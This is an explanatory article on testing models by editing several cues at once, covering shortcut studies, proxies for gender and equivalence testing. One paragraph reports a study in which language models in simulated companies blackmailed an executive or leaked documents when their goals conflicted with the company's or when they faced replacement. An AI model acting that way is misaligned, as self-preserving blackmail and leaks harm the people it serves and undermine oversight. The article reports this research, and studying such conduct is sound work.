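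Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues reported on nearly all the gene pairs in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016). They used automated crossing to make about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. For essential genes, which they couldn't delete, they used versions that work less well at higher temperatures. They compared the growth of each double mutant with the growth expected from the two single mutants. For example, if each mutation alone reduces growth to 0.9 of normal, both together should reduce it to 0.81. Growth well below that is a negative interaction, which is also the kind that redundant cues produce.

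They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. Kuzmin and colleagues note that in about 10,000 of the negative cases, deleting two nonessential genes together killed the yeast, though it survived losing either one alone. The 5,000 nonessential genes form about 12.5 million pairs, so only around one pair in 1,250 was lethal. A researcher who tried a few hundred pairs at random could easily have found no lethal ones and might have concluded that the genes had no backups.

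There are 36 billion possible triples of genes, about 2,000 times as many as pairs, which is too many to test exhaustively. Kuzmin and colleagues chose pairs of genes with a wide range of properties and combined them with mutations in about 1,200 other strains. They tested 195,666 triples, about one in 184,000, and found 3,196 cases where growth was worse than expected from the single and double mutants. About a third of these involved connections that had not shown up in their tests of pairs, while the rest made the effect of an existing pair worse.

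The average interaction among three genes was about 25 percent weaker than the average interaction between two. But Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that the whole genome contains about 100 million three-gene interactions, on the order of 100 times the number of two-gene interactions. They extrapolated that estimate from a tiny sample that contained errors. In one set of triples that they checked in detail, they estimated that the rate of missed interactions was about 40 percent and the rate of false ones was about 20 percent.

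The scale of measurement matters here too. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, object that the score for triples predicts growth by multiplying but measures departures from the prediction by subtracting. Mixing the two never changes the sign of an interaction between two genes, but it can do so for three. Suppose growth is 0.8 after any one mutation, 0.4 after any two and 0.1 after all three. On a consistently multiplicative scale, the expected growth of the triple mutant is

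$$\frac{0.4^3}{0.8^3} = 0.125$$

so 0.1 is a negative interaction. The mixed score instead predicts growth of −0.064, which is impossible, and any growth at all then counts as a positive interaction. When Chitra and colleagues reanalysed 7,957 three-gene interactions from two studies by Kuzmin's group, 12 percent changed sign. They also identified nearly 500 negative interactions that the original studies had not reported. A tester who moves on from pairs of cues to triples should therefore settle on a scale first.

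Many genes can interact without being redundant, and testing large combinations is indispensable only when the parts can replace one another. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, traced an unusual shape of yeast colony to five places in the genome. At each place, they found a gene whose deletion alone made the shape disappear. The shape depended on all five genes, as a model's output can depend on both of two cues, so single deletions were enough to find the genes in yeast that already had the shape.

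Judging by single deletions, yeast needs only about 20 percent of its genes. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that when pairs of deletions are also considered, it needs more than 70 percent to grow well. They expect that including triples would raise the requirement to nearly the whole genome. Nobody has tested that prediction, but if it is right, then by this measure pairs correct most of the error from relying on single deletions.

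These proportions come from yeast, and there is no reason to expect them in a classifier. Kuzmin and colleagues' way of narrowing the search is more useful to a tester. Pairs of genes that interacted with similar sets of other genes tended to have more three-gene interactions (correlation 0.41). Pairs that interacted strongly with each other also tended to have more, but the correlation was weaker (0.23). After testing pairs of cues, a tester could likewise start on triples by adding a third cue to the pairs whose two cues behave most alike. Because these correlations are modest, some of the triples that matter will come late in that order.

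## What editing several cues has shown about trained models

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars pictures to find out what an image classifier learns when its training data contain two shortcuts. Each picture shows a car against a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with another object to its right, such as a stop sign or a cow. The classifier has to label the car as a city type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background matched the car's type in 95 percent of pictures, and so did the object, independently of the background. Both matched in 90.25 percent of pictures and neither did in 0.25 percent.

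The test pictures contained every combination equally often. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 97.6 percent when they weighted the test results by how common each combination had been in training. They measured how far accuracy fell below that figure when the cues did not match the car.

| What disagrees with the car | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
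| Background only | 82.3% | 15.3 |
| Object only | 86.4% | 11.2 |
| Background and object | 28.4% | 69.2 |

The first two drops add up to 26.5 points, so someone testing one cue at a time would have badly underestimated the effect of changing both. The network's accuracy fell to 28.4 percent, while guessing would have been right half the time. The network was usually giving the answer that the background and object indicated, even though the car was clearly visible.

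Each of these pictures contains a background or object of the opposite type, although Li and colleagues describe the shortcuts as absent. The pictures are therefore conflict edits, and they don't show how well the network would recognise a car with nothing around it.

### Redundancy or addition?

The table looks like evidence of redundancy. To check, we need the accuracy on pictures in which both cues match the car. Li and colleagues' weighted average implies that it was about 99.2 percent. The interaction in accuracy is then

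$$99.2 - 82.3 - 86.4 + 28.4 = -41.1 \text{ points}$$

Redundant cues produce a negative interaction, but so does an accuracy scale that flattens near 100 percent. Converting the four accuracies to log-odds gives a very different result.

| Cues that match the car | Accuracy | Log-odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.2% | 4.81 |
| Object only | 82.3% | 1.54 |
| Background only | 86.4% | 1.85 |
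| Neither | 28.4% | −0.92 |

Changing the background lowers the log-odds by 3.27, and changing the object lowers them by 2.96. If these effects added up, changing both would leave log-odds of −1.42, or an accuracy of about 19 percent. The actual accuracy was higher, so on the log-odds scale the joint change did slightly less damage than the two separate changes combined, whereas redundancy would make it do more.

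The results fit a network that adds evidence of nearly equal weight from the car (about 1.7) and two shortcuts, the background (1.6) and the object (1.5). The car and one shortcut outweigh the other shortcut if it points the wrong way, but the car is outweighed if both do. The label therefore has redundant support in most pictures, even though the evidence is additive. Changing the background alone leaves five answers in six correct.

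This calculation is rough because it uses the accuracy of whole groups of pictures, and a group's log-odds can differ from the average of the network's log-odds on each picture. Also, 99.2 percent is only about two errors in 250 pictures, and with four the interaction would have been slightly negative. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence of redundancy in how the network combines the cues, but doesn't rule out a small amount. A better test would record the network's log-odds for the same car in all four settings.

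The size of the joint effect also varies between training runs. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) trained their own ResNet-50 on UrbanCars, and its accuracy was 45.8 percent on the combination it handled worst. That is still poor, but well above the 28.4 percent that Li and colleagues found when both cues disagreed with the car.

### Suppressing one shortcut during training

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether existing methods for removing shortcuts still work when there are two. Some of these methods, such as SUBG, use labels that identify the shortcut in each training picture. SUBG resamples the pictures so that the labelled shortcut no longer predicts the answer. The table shows the drop in accuracy for networks trained in four ways. Negative numbers are gains.

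| Training | Background disagrees | Object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| SUBG with background labels | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| SUBG with object labels | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| SUBG with both labels | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

When SUBG was given only background labels, it removed the network's reliance on the background but more than tripled the drop caused by the object. When it was given only object labels, the drop caused by the background nearly quadrupled. Three other methods that use shortcut labels showed the same pattern, though with the mildest method the drop caused by the unlabeled shortcut rose by only about a fifth to a quarter.

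The joint column shows that, in the network trained with background labels, changing both cues did about as much damage as changing the object alone. The background had stopped contributing, so the two cues were no longer redundant or additive. A tester who checked only the background would have reported a complete success.

Using both labels fixed both problems, but SUBG's weighted accuracy fell to 71.1 percent, probably because there are so few training pictures in which neither the background nor the object matches the car. Making all the combinations equally common means discarding most of the other pictures.

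Each row describes a separately trained network, so the table shows what a network learns in place of a suppressed shortcut. It does not show how the original network would respond to losing the shortcut, so the results are not evidence of a backup cue taking over. Similarly, in the linear model with duplicated cues, if the weight on one copy were held at zero, training would put the weight on the other copy.

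Some methods try to do without labels by treating whatever a network learns early as the shortcut. That fails here because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. Li and colleagues compared its answers with each cue on validation pictures in which car, background and object varied independently. After one pass through the training data, 82.6 percent of the answers matched the background and 60.6 percent matched the object. After the second pass, each figure was about 71 percent. (An ignored cue would match half the time.)

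One such method, called JTT, gives more weight to the training examples that an early version of the network gets wrong. When Li and colleagues used the network after one training pass as that early version, the drop caused by the background fell to 8.1 points, but the drop caused by the object rose to 13.3. When they used the network after two passes, the drop was 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object, so one extra pass reversed which shortcut the method suppressed. Park and colleagues also found that further training can change a network's reliance on a texture. Both findings mean that a test result holds only for the version of the network that was tested.

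Training can suppress one shortcut without strengthening another. Li and colleagues developed a method that trains a separate last layer for each way of altering the pictures, plus one for unaltered pictures. Another classifier estimates which alteration is present and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. With this method, the drops were 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. But the method requires researchers to know in advance which shortcuts to alter.

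### Adding shortcuts to the training data

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, approached the competition between cues from the other direction, by adding shortcuts to the training pictures. They used ImageNet-9, a collection of photographs sorted into nine broad categories, and prepared five versions of it:

- the objects alone
- objects with their backgrounds
- objects with watermarks
- objects with backgrounds and a watermark
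- objects with backgrounds and two watermarks, one reading "copyright" and the other a web address

The watermarks varied in font, size and position. Zhao and colleagues tested each resulting network on pictures with a random background, with a random watermark, and with both.

Networks trained on the objects alone did best overall. Those trained with backgrounds did worst, and those trained with watermarks did much better, so Zhao and colleagues call the background a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one. Networks trained with both cues fell in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that the watermark made these networks rely somewhat less on the background. They warn that a method that happens to remove the weak shortcut may make a network rely more on the strong one.

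This agrees with the UrbanCars results, where networks relied more on one cue when the other no longer competed with it. But the main comparison is between networks trained on different data, so it shows how the cues competed during training. It doesn't show whether either cue was enough for a network that had learned both, so it is not evidence that the cues were redundant or additive within one network.

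### A shortcut that removal could not reveal

UrbanCars and the MiMu watermarks are artificial, but Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that had got into ImageNet by accident. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. ResNet-50 recognised only 48 percent of these cartons, compared with 76 percent of objects across all classes.

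To test the watermark's effect, Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark over every validation photograph to make ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, including some trained on billions of pictures, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. The watermark's presence mattered more than its content, since theirs used characters meaning "shortcut" and still lowered accuracy.

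Removing cues from the original validation photographs could not have exposed this reliance because those photographs did not contain the watermark, so Li and colleagues had to add it.

The results also give a rough idea of how the watermark combines with the carton itself. Adding the watermark raised the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" by 42 percentage points in photographs of cartons and by 8 points across all photographs. The second increase is smaller in points, but it was about a hundredfold because the probability started at 0.07 percent. Which effect looks larger again depends on the scale, so these figures don't settle whether the watermark needs a carton to have its full effect. Averages like these also can't show how the two cues combine in a single picture.

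Li and colleagues measured reliance on two other ImageNet shortcuts, texture and background, using a separate set of altered pictures for each. After ordinary training, the network's accuracy fell by 69.4 points on pictures repainted with other textures, but by only 5.2 when objects appeared on backgrounds from random categories. The second result may understate how much the network can use backgrounds, since it could still use the object to classify the picture. Changing background and texture together would have been a better test of whether one cue compensates when the other is altered.

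Here too, the cues seemed to compete during training. When Li and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on repainted pictures, the drop on unfamiliar textures shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the boost the watermark gave to cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. The researchers suggest that this happens because repainting leaves the watermark visible, or even makes it stand out more.

### Correcting cues inside a trained network

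Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and kept both networks fixed throughout. They compared each UrbanCars picture with three edited references. The first replaced the background with a scene of the opposite type, the second deleted the object but kept the original scene, and the third changed both.

They then ran a network on the original picture and, one layer at a time, replaced its internal activity at the cue's location with activity from the reference. In the early layers, this form of noising reproduced most of the effect of editing the picture, but in deeper layers it often reproduced little. In 86 to 89 percent of UrbanCars cases, the replacement reproduced no more than a fifth of the effect for at least three layers in a row, typically starting a little over 60 percent of the way through the network.

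By that point, information from the cue had spread beyond its original location, so the rest of the network's activity could sustain the answer, much as a second cue could. The claim in the paper's subtitle that classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed refers to the lasting influence of cues that the network has already processed when the researchers overwrite their original location. It does not apply to a cue missing from the picture, which the network never receives.

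Wang and Lu next trained a small module to imitate the reference activity, so that it could correct a network without an edited picture. They applied it to the background, the object or both. To measure success, they compared the corrected prediction with the prediction for a picture in which both cues had been changed. A *residual* of 1 means the correction brought the two predictions no closer, and 0 means they match.

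| Correction | Accuracy on worst combination | Residual for both cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 1.00 |
| Background | 68.1% | 0.55 |
| Object | 65.8% | 0.58 |
| Both at one layer | 78.3% | 0.19 |
| Background, then object | 80.1% | 0.14 |

Correcting the background alone lowers the residual by 0.45, and correcting the object alone lowers it by 0.42. The two effects appear to be additive, since their sum, 0.87, is very close to the 0.86 reduction from correcting one after the other.

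However, the residual uses a measure of difference that grows roughly with the square of small changes in the probabilities. Taking square roots to roughly adjust for this gives reductions of 0.26 and 0.24 for the single corrections, and 0.63 for the two in sequence. After this adjustment, the joint correction does more than the separate ones combined, as it would if the cues were partly redundant. We can't tell which of these readings is right from the published averages, but we could from the log-odds for each picture.

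Correcting both cues at a single layer worked less well than correcting the background first and the object at the same layer or later. Wang and Lu attribute this to the background's larger area and earlier influence on the rest of the network. A joint edit inside a network can therefore fall short because it is made at the wrong depth for one of the cues. Editing the picture itself avoids this problem.

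### Did the other cue become more influential?

Wang and Lu report that correcting one shortcut sometimes strengthened the other. In 11.8 percent of single-cue UrbanCars cases, the residual for the uncorrected cue rose by more than 0.05. On average, the object's residual rose from 1.00 to 1.05 after they corrected the background, and the background's rose to 1.04 after they corrected the object. They consider the effect small but still a reason to test shortcuts jointly.

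The advice is sound, but the measurement doesn't establish that the other cue gained influence. Wang and Lu calculate the object's residual by comparing the corrected prediction with the prediction for a picture that lacks the object but still has its original background. After a correction to the background, the two predictions differ because of the background as well as the object.

To see the problem, suppose a simple model adds log-odds of 1 from the car, 2 or −2 from the background, and 1 from the object if it is present.

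| Picture | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Original, with every cue supporting the answer | 4 |
| Object deleted | 3 |
| Background corrected to the opposite type | 0 |

Before the correction, the prediction differed by 1 from the prediction without the object. Afterward it differed by 3, so the object's residual rose, even though the object contributed exactly 1 in both cases. A tester would have to calculate the interaction between the two cues to find out whether the object's influence had grown.

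### Cues that the selection leaves out

Wang and Lu studied a cue only if editing it alone lowered the network's score for its original answer by at least 0.5. This is reasonable because they wanted to trace the edit's effect through the layers, which requires an effect to exist. About half of the candidate cases passed across Waterbirds (the pictures of waterbirds and landbirds) and UrbanCars.

The cases that failed would be the most interesting for a study of redundancy. Under the either-cue rule, the object would fail whenever the background was present. The background might still pass, because Wang and Lu replaced it with one of the opposite type. But it would fail under a gated rule in which it was only a backup for the object.

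The excluded half therefore probably mixes cues that the network ignores with cues that have a backup, so the overall results are little guide to how common full redundancy is. Lowering the threshold would not help much, since changing a fully redundant cue alone has no effect. Wang and Lu had already made pictures with both cues changed, so the obvious next step would be to check whether changing both lowered the score in the pictures where neither cue passed the threshold alone.

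Another of their experiments shows that a network can retain a cue's influence after a more thorough deletion. It used LEACE, which transforms a network's internal activity so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a chosen property in it. A linear classifier could identify the type of shortcut 92.4 percent of the time before the transformation and 50.9 percent afterward, which is hardly better than guessing. But the network's predictions still had a residual of 0.28 relative to the cue-free picture. Either the network was using the information in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, or other parts of the network had already acted on it.

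### Names, pronouns and proxies

People who design hiring or lending systems face a similar difficulty when they delete a protected attribute such as gender or race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) explains that a model that never sees the attribute may still treat people according to it, because other information about them can encode it redundantly. These *proxies* might include a postcode, a first name or a list of hobbies.

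No single proxy has to be strong. Suppose that a text contains ten words, each of which is 1.5 times as likely to appear in a woman's application as in a man's, independently of the others. If applicants are equally likely to be men or women, one such word makes it only 60 percent likely that the applicant is a woman. All ten together give odds of

$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

to one, or a probability of about 98 percent. Removing any one of the ten still leaves odds of 38 to one, so deleting them one at a time would reveal little, as with the ten copies of a cue in the linear model.

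*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, with and without explicit gender cues (first names and pronouns). For each occupation, it compared how often the classifiers correctly recognised the women and the men who worked in it. Removing the cues narrowed the gaps but did not eliminate them, and the gaps tended to follow the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. Such a classifier could therefore make it harder for people to be recognised in occupations where their gender is already underrepresented.

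The gap that remains after this joint edit is consistent with proxies for gender in the rest of the text, but it doesn't prove that the classifiers used gender. Women and men in the same occupation may describe different specialities, and a classifier could recognise some specialities better than others for reasons unrelated to gender. Distinguishing between these explanations would take further edits, such as changing only the speciality.

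A classifier trained without names and pronouns may learn to rely more on other cues, as happened with the shortcut methods tested on UrbanCars. To find out whether the original classifier already used the proxies, a tester would have to delete the names and pronouns from biographies and run that same classifier on them.

### Two triggers for harmful behaviour

A cue in a prompt can also be a whole fact about a situation. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed language models in simulated companies, where the models could read emails and act on their own. The researchers varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with the goal it had given the model, and whether the company planned to replace the model. They then tested whether the model would harm the company, for example by blackmailing an executive or leaking documents to a competitor.

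Some models acted harmfully when they faced only a goal conflict, and some did so when they faced only the threat of replacement. Harmful behaviour was rare or absent when they faced neither. Removing only the threat of replacement from a prompt with both could therefore give a misleading null result.

Either fact can trigger the behaviour, but the two aren't necessarily redundant, because a model might blackmail someone more often when both are present than when only one is. If a model nearly always resorts to blackmail when one fact is present, though, adding the second can hardly raise the rate. Scenarios that produce moderate rates would be more informative, because the second fact could then have a visible effect.

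## What can stay hidden after several cues have been edited

On UrbanCars, changing the background and the object together exposed a reliance that changing either one had understated. But a joint edit can also leave the output unchanged, and the tester then has to decide whether the model really ignores the edited cues. Suppose the tester lists the cues that might matter, removes them in every combination, and finds that two of them, A and B, never make a difference. The argument then goes like this:

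1. The list is complete, so it includes every cue that could sustain the output in place of A and B.
2. Each edit removed its cue and changed nothing else.
3. The model handled the edited inputs as it handles ordinary ones.
4. The measurement could have detected any change large enough to matter.
5. Removing A, B or both left the output unchanged, whichever other cues were present.

Therefore the model does not use A or B on these inputs.

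If all five premises hold, they rule out contingent dependence on A or B under removal. "These inputs" means the originals and the versions the tester can make by removing cues from them, so the model might still respond to A in another kind of text. Premises 1 to 4 are assumptions. Premise 5 is the result of the experiment, although a tester can rarely test every combination when there are more than a few cues.

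### A third cue that nobody listed

Suppose that any one of three cues is enough for log-odds of 3:

$$L = 3\min(1,\; A + B + C)$$

Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. In a job application, A could be the applicant's name, B a pronoun and C membership of a women's football club. The tester knows about the name and the pronoun but has overlooked the club.

| Edit | Probability if the club is mentioned | Probability if it is not |
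|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Name removed | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Pronoun removed | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Both removed | 0.953 | 0.5 |

If every application mentions the club, the tester gets the same probability four times and calculates an interaction of zero. A model that ignored names and pronouns would give the same results.

The list has to include legitimate cues too. If ten years of relevant experience alone raised the score to its maximum, that would hide the effect of gender just as well.

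In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés for jobs in Singapore that contained no names but mentioned languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of an ethnic group and gender. They asked language models to guess each applicant's ethnicity from the full résumé, then again as they successively removed hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 on the full résumés, where 1 is perfect. Its score hardly changed after the first three removals, but fell to 0.130 when the languages were also removed.

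Tan and colleagues correctly concluded that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity. But the results don't show that the other markers are uninformative, because the languages were still there whenever another marker was removed.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, object to this fixed order. They wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and varied the description of community work and interests. Models still identified the intended background 75.7 percent of the time on average, and every time when the description was explicit. Because these were different résumés, we can't infer from this result how Gemini would have done on the Singapore ones. Testing it on the Singapore résumés with only the languages removed would have settled that question.

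### Features that survive the removal of their cues

A model can sometimes infer a feature even when no single remaining cue expresses it clearly. In the 2026 study *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, researchers replaced all names and pronouns in letters for applicants to a medical residency with female ones, and models still classified the applicant's gender correctly 63 percent of the time. After the researchers repeatedly masked the most telling remaining words, accuracy was still 60 percent, which they report as better than chance.

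*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained strongly recoverable from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewriting. The words that revealed gender were themselves neutral, such as "Fachkraft" (skilled worker), which someone listing gender cues would probably leave out.

A tester can partly check whether the list of cues is complete by asking a second model to guess the feature from the edited text. If it guesses well, some cue is still there, but the model under test may not use it. For example, when Chen and Xiao had models score their résumés for suitability, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. A poor guess doesn't show that the list is complete, since the model under test may be better at picking up faint cues.

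### When absence is itself a signal

A model may treat the absence of a cue as evidence, even when the cue was removed to withhold evidence. Suppose a classifier treats an applicant as a man unless the text indicates otherwise. Deleting "he" from every sentence would then leave its output unchanged, but replacing "he" with "she" would change it.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, produced this kind of reliance in a skin lesion classifier. In their training images, every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it and no malignant one did. They penalised the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It then recognised 88 percent of malignant lesions in images without a patch, but only 17 percent when they added one. The network was still using the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. A tester who only removes cues would have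 missed this, because the malignant images contained no patch to remove.

Hesse and colleagues then penalised the patch's influence on the "malignant" score as well, which raised the figure from 17 to 43 percent. They consider the bias largely gone because the network now did as well on images without patches as one trained on unbiased data. But testing on images without patches doesn't measure how the network responds to a patch, and a drop from 88 to 43 percent is large. Some of that drop may come simply from pasting a strange object into the image.

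Deleting a cue can also change something else, in which case premise 2 fails. Tan and colleagues made their neutral résumés by leaving out the whole section on languages and interests, because almost any text there would have had some cultural association. This also made the résumés less complete. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between résumés with and without such a section, the models usually preferred the one that had it, even if its content indicated no particular group. If a model scores applicants lower for a cue and also scores incomplete résumés lower, deleting the section removes one penalty and adds another, and the two may cancel.

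### Larger edits make stranger inputs

Removing another cue eliminates a possible backup, but it also makes the input less like the model's training data. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a classifier that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the classifier's answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They report that this bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

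A large joint edit may therefore change the output by confusing the model, even if the model doesn't rely on the edited cues. The bias can also produce a false null result, because a scan that the classifier already labelled "healthy" will keep that label whatever the tester blacks out.

The usual remedy is to make a control edit of the same size to parts of the input that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed 14.9 percent of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 percent, so the first result is little evidence that the model relies on gender.

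Each combination of removed cues needs its own control, a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the removal does. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a smaller model changed its answer in 6 percent of cases when the paraphrase altered 5 percent of the text, and in 14 percent of cases when it altered 60 percent of the text. So if removing one cue changes 6 percent of answers and removing many together changes 14 percent, the cues may look redundant when the model is only reacting to a larger edit.

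A control can also strengthen the evidence that a model relies on a feature. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compared inserting "Black" with inserting "standing" at the same place in a text. "Black" shifted the models' average score on a selection task by 0.102 and "standing" shifted it by −0.008, so the effect of "Black" wasn't a reaction to just any extra word.

Controls are imperfect because the tester has to know which parts are irrelevant. Yang and colleagues note that a paraphrase may slightly alter the meaning of a medical case, which would inflate the control effect and make a real effect harder to detect. They therefore read a null result as "indistinguishable from the control" rather than as proof of no effect.

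Sridhar and colleagues instead add a small layer to correct the model's outputs, and fit it so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on intact ones. This is risky in a test of reliance, because the layer may also undo part of the real effect of losing a cue.

### Showing that an effect is small

Some measurements could hardly detect reliance. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five language models to rank job, loan and medical cases, with ties allowed. When the candidates differed only in a name that indicated their race, the models tied them every time. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence that the models ignored race.

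Recording only the final answer can also hide an effect. When Yang and colleagues edited gender in biographies of professors and nurses, changing it to female lowered a model's log-odds for "professor" by about 0.5. But swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the log-odds were usually too far from zero for the shift to change their sign.

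A tester with too few inputs will miss effects even with a good measure. Suppose that removing A and B lowers the log-odds by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across inputs. With 20 inputs, the standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{20} = 0.22$, and a conventional significance test will miss the effect about three times in four, so a non-significant difference is not evidence that removing A and B has no effect.

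An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that an effect is large enough to matter, whereas a standard significance test starts from the assumption that there is no effect. Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain the procedure in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. Before the experiment, the tester chooses a margin $\delta$, below which an effect is too small to matter. The tester may reject the starting assumption, with an error rate of 5 percent, if the 90 percent confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

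If the true average effect is zero and its standard deviation across inputs is $s$, the number of inputs needed for an 80 percent chance of passing is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 comes from the error rate and the 1.282 from the desired chance of passing. With $s = 1$ and a margin of 0.2, the tester needs about 214 inputs. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises this to about 856. With 20 inputs, the interval extends 0.37 on either side of the estimate, so the test could not pass at either margin even if the estimate were zero.

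A joint null result also requires every combination to pass. If three combinations each have an 80 percent chance of passing and the tests are independent, all three will pass only about 51 percent of the time.

Vohra and Ravikiran show how much data it can take to rule out a meaningful effect. In another version of their ranking test, the four candidates also differed in quality, so the models couldn't tie them. In hiring, the estimated effect of a Black name compared with a white one was 0.03 rank positions, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20. This was inconclusive because the interval extended beyond their margin for a negligible effect, 0.067 positions in either direction. After 12,000 more placements, the interval ran from −0.044 to 0.060, which is inside the margin. The results for loans and medical cases remained inconclusive.

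They also planted artificial disparities to check which ones the test could detect. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. Their basic profiles contained no demographic cues, so a backup cue to race is unlikely to explain the null result in hiring, though that result covers only names.

Testers sometimes calculate the margin afterward, as the smallest one at which the data would have passed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its results this way because, with more than 11,000 pairs of trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. This margin is informative, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that it shows only which effects the data exclude. If it is wider than anyone would have accepted in advance, the result is inconclusive.

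### Effects that cancel in the average

An equivalence test can pass even when the model uses the cue on every input. Suppose half the applications are for engineering jobs and half are for nursing jobs, and removing the applicant's name raises the log-odds by 1 for engineering and lowers them by 1 for nursing. The average effect is zero and the standard deviation is 1, as in the worked example. With 214 inputs, the test would have an 80 percent chance of declaring the effect negligible, even though the edit changed every output by 1.

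Interactions can also cancel out when averaged over inputs. If two cues are redundant in half of the inputs (an interaction of −3) and strengthen each other in the other half (+3), the average interaction is 0, the same as if their effects simply added up.

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) gives a real example of cancellation, though between errors rather than cue edits. A language model filled in missing answers to a survey on disaster preparedness. Its average error was about zero because it overestimated the answers of 47 less vulnerable people by 0.340 and underestimated those of 39 especially vulnerable people by 0.410.

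Besides reporting results by group, testers can average the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction. The sizes can't cancel out, but random variation makes their average larger than zero even for a cue the model ignores, so testers also need a control.

### Retraining the model or looking inside it

A tester could avoid strange inputs by retraining the model on data in which the cues vary independently, or on inputs with parts already masked, but this tests a different model. Suppose the original classifier follows the gated rule, using the name if there is one and the pronoun otherwise. If names no longer predict the label in the new data but pronouns still do, the retrained classifier will learn to ignore names. Removing the name will then have no effect on its predictions, even though the original classifier relies on the name whenever it is present.

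Establishing a null result by retraining also takes many training runs, because each trained model counts as only one observation. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods that used two runs of each. Given how much the runs varied, the comparison had about a 3 percent chance of showing that the methods' scores were within 0.01 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. An 80 percent chance would have taken twelve runs per method.

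Retraining shows whether a model can perform the task without a cue, which may be what a developer wants to know. A better way to learn which cues the existing model uses is to test it unchanged on inputs where the cues vary independently.

Other testers look for the cue inside the network. They often train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict a feature from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may hardly use it, as happened with the vehicles in the digit-and-vehicle pictures. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models, and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Switching off the relevant component is a stronger test, but self-repair can hide the component's effect.

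Researchers who inspect a model's internals still need inputs in which the cues differ. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, of which it uses only one. A simplified account in which the model uses the other input can still pass a standard formal test of whether the account matches the model. Its predictions fail only when the two inputs differ. One commenter suggests that such an account is acceptable if it states that the inputs must be equal. The author replies that the account's predictions would then be correct, but it still wouldn't explain how the model works.

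### What a tester may claim

The results support the following claims for a tester who has removed a name and a pronoun from job applications, provided the edits were clean and the measurements precise enough.

| Edits that left the score unchanged | Supported claim | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | The score did not depend on the name while the rest of the application was in place | The name determined the score, and the pronoun took over when it was gone |
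| Name alone; pronoun alone | Neither cue was necessary while the other was present | Either cue is enough, and the score depends on having at least one |
| Name alone; pronoun alone; both together | The score did not depend on either cue, or on having at least one, while the rest was in place | A third cue, such as the football club, sustains the score |

The bottom row requires all three edits. If the tester only removes both cues at once, their effects may cancel, for example when one raises the score by as much as the other lowers it.

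To conclude from the bottom row that the model does not use the name or the pronoun on these inputs, the tester also needs a complete list of possible backups and the results of removing them. The stronger claim that the model does not use gender on these inputs also requires showing that no other cue to gender affects the score.
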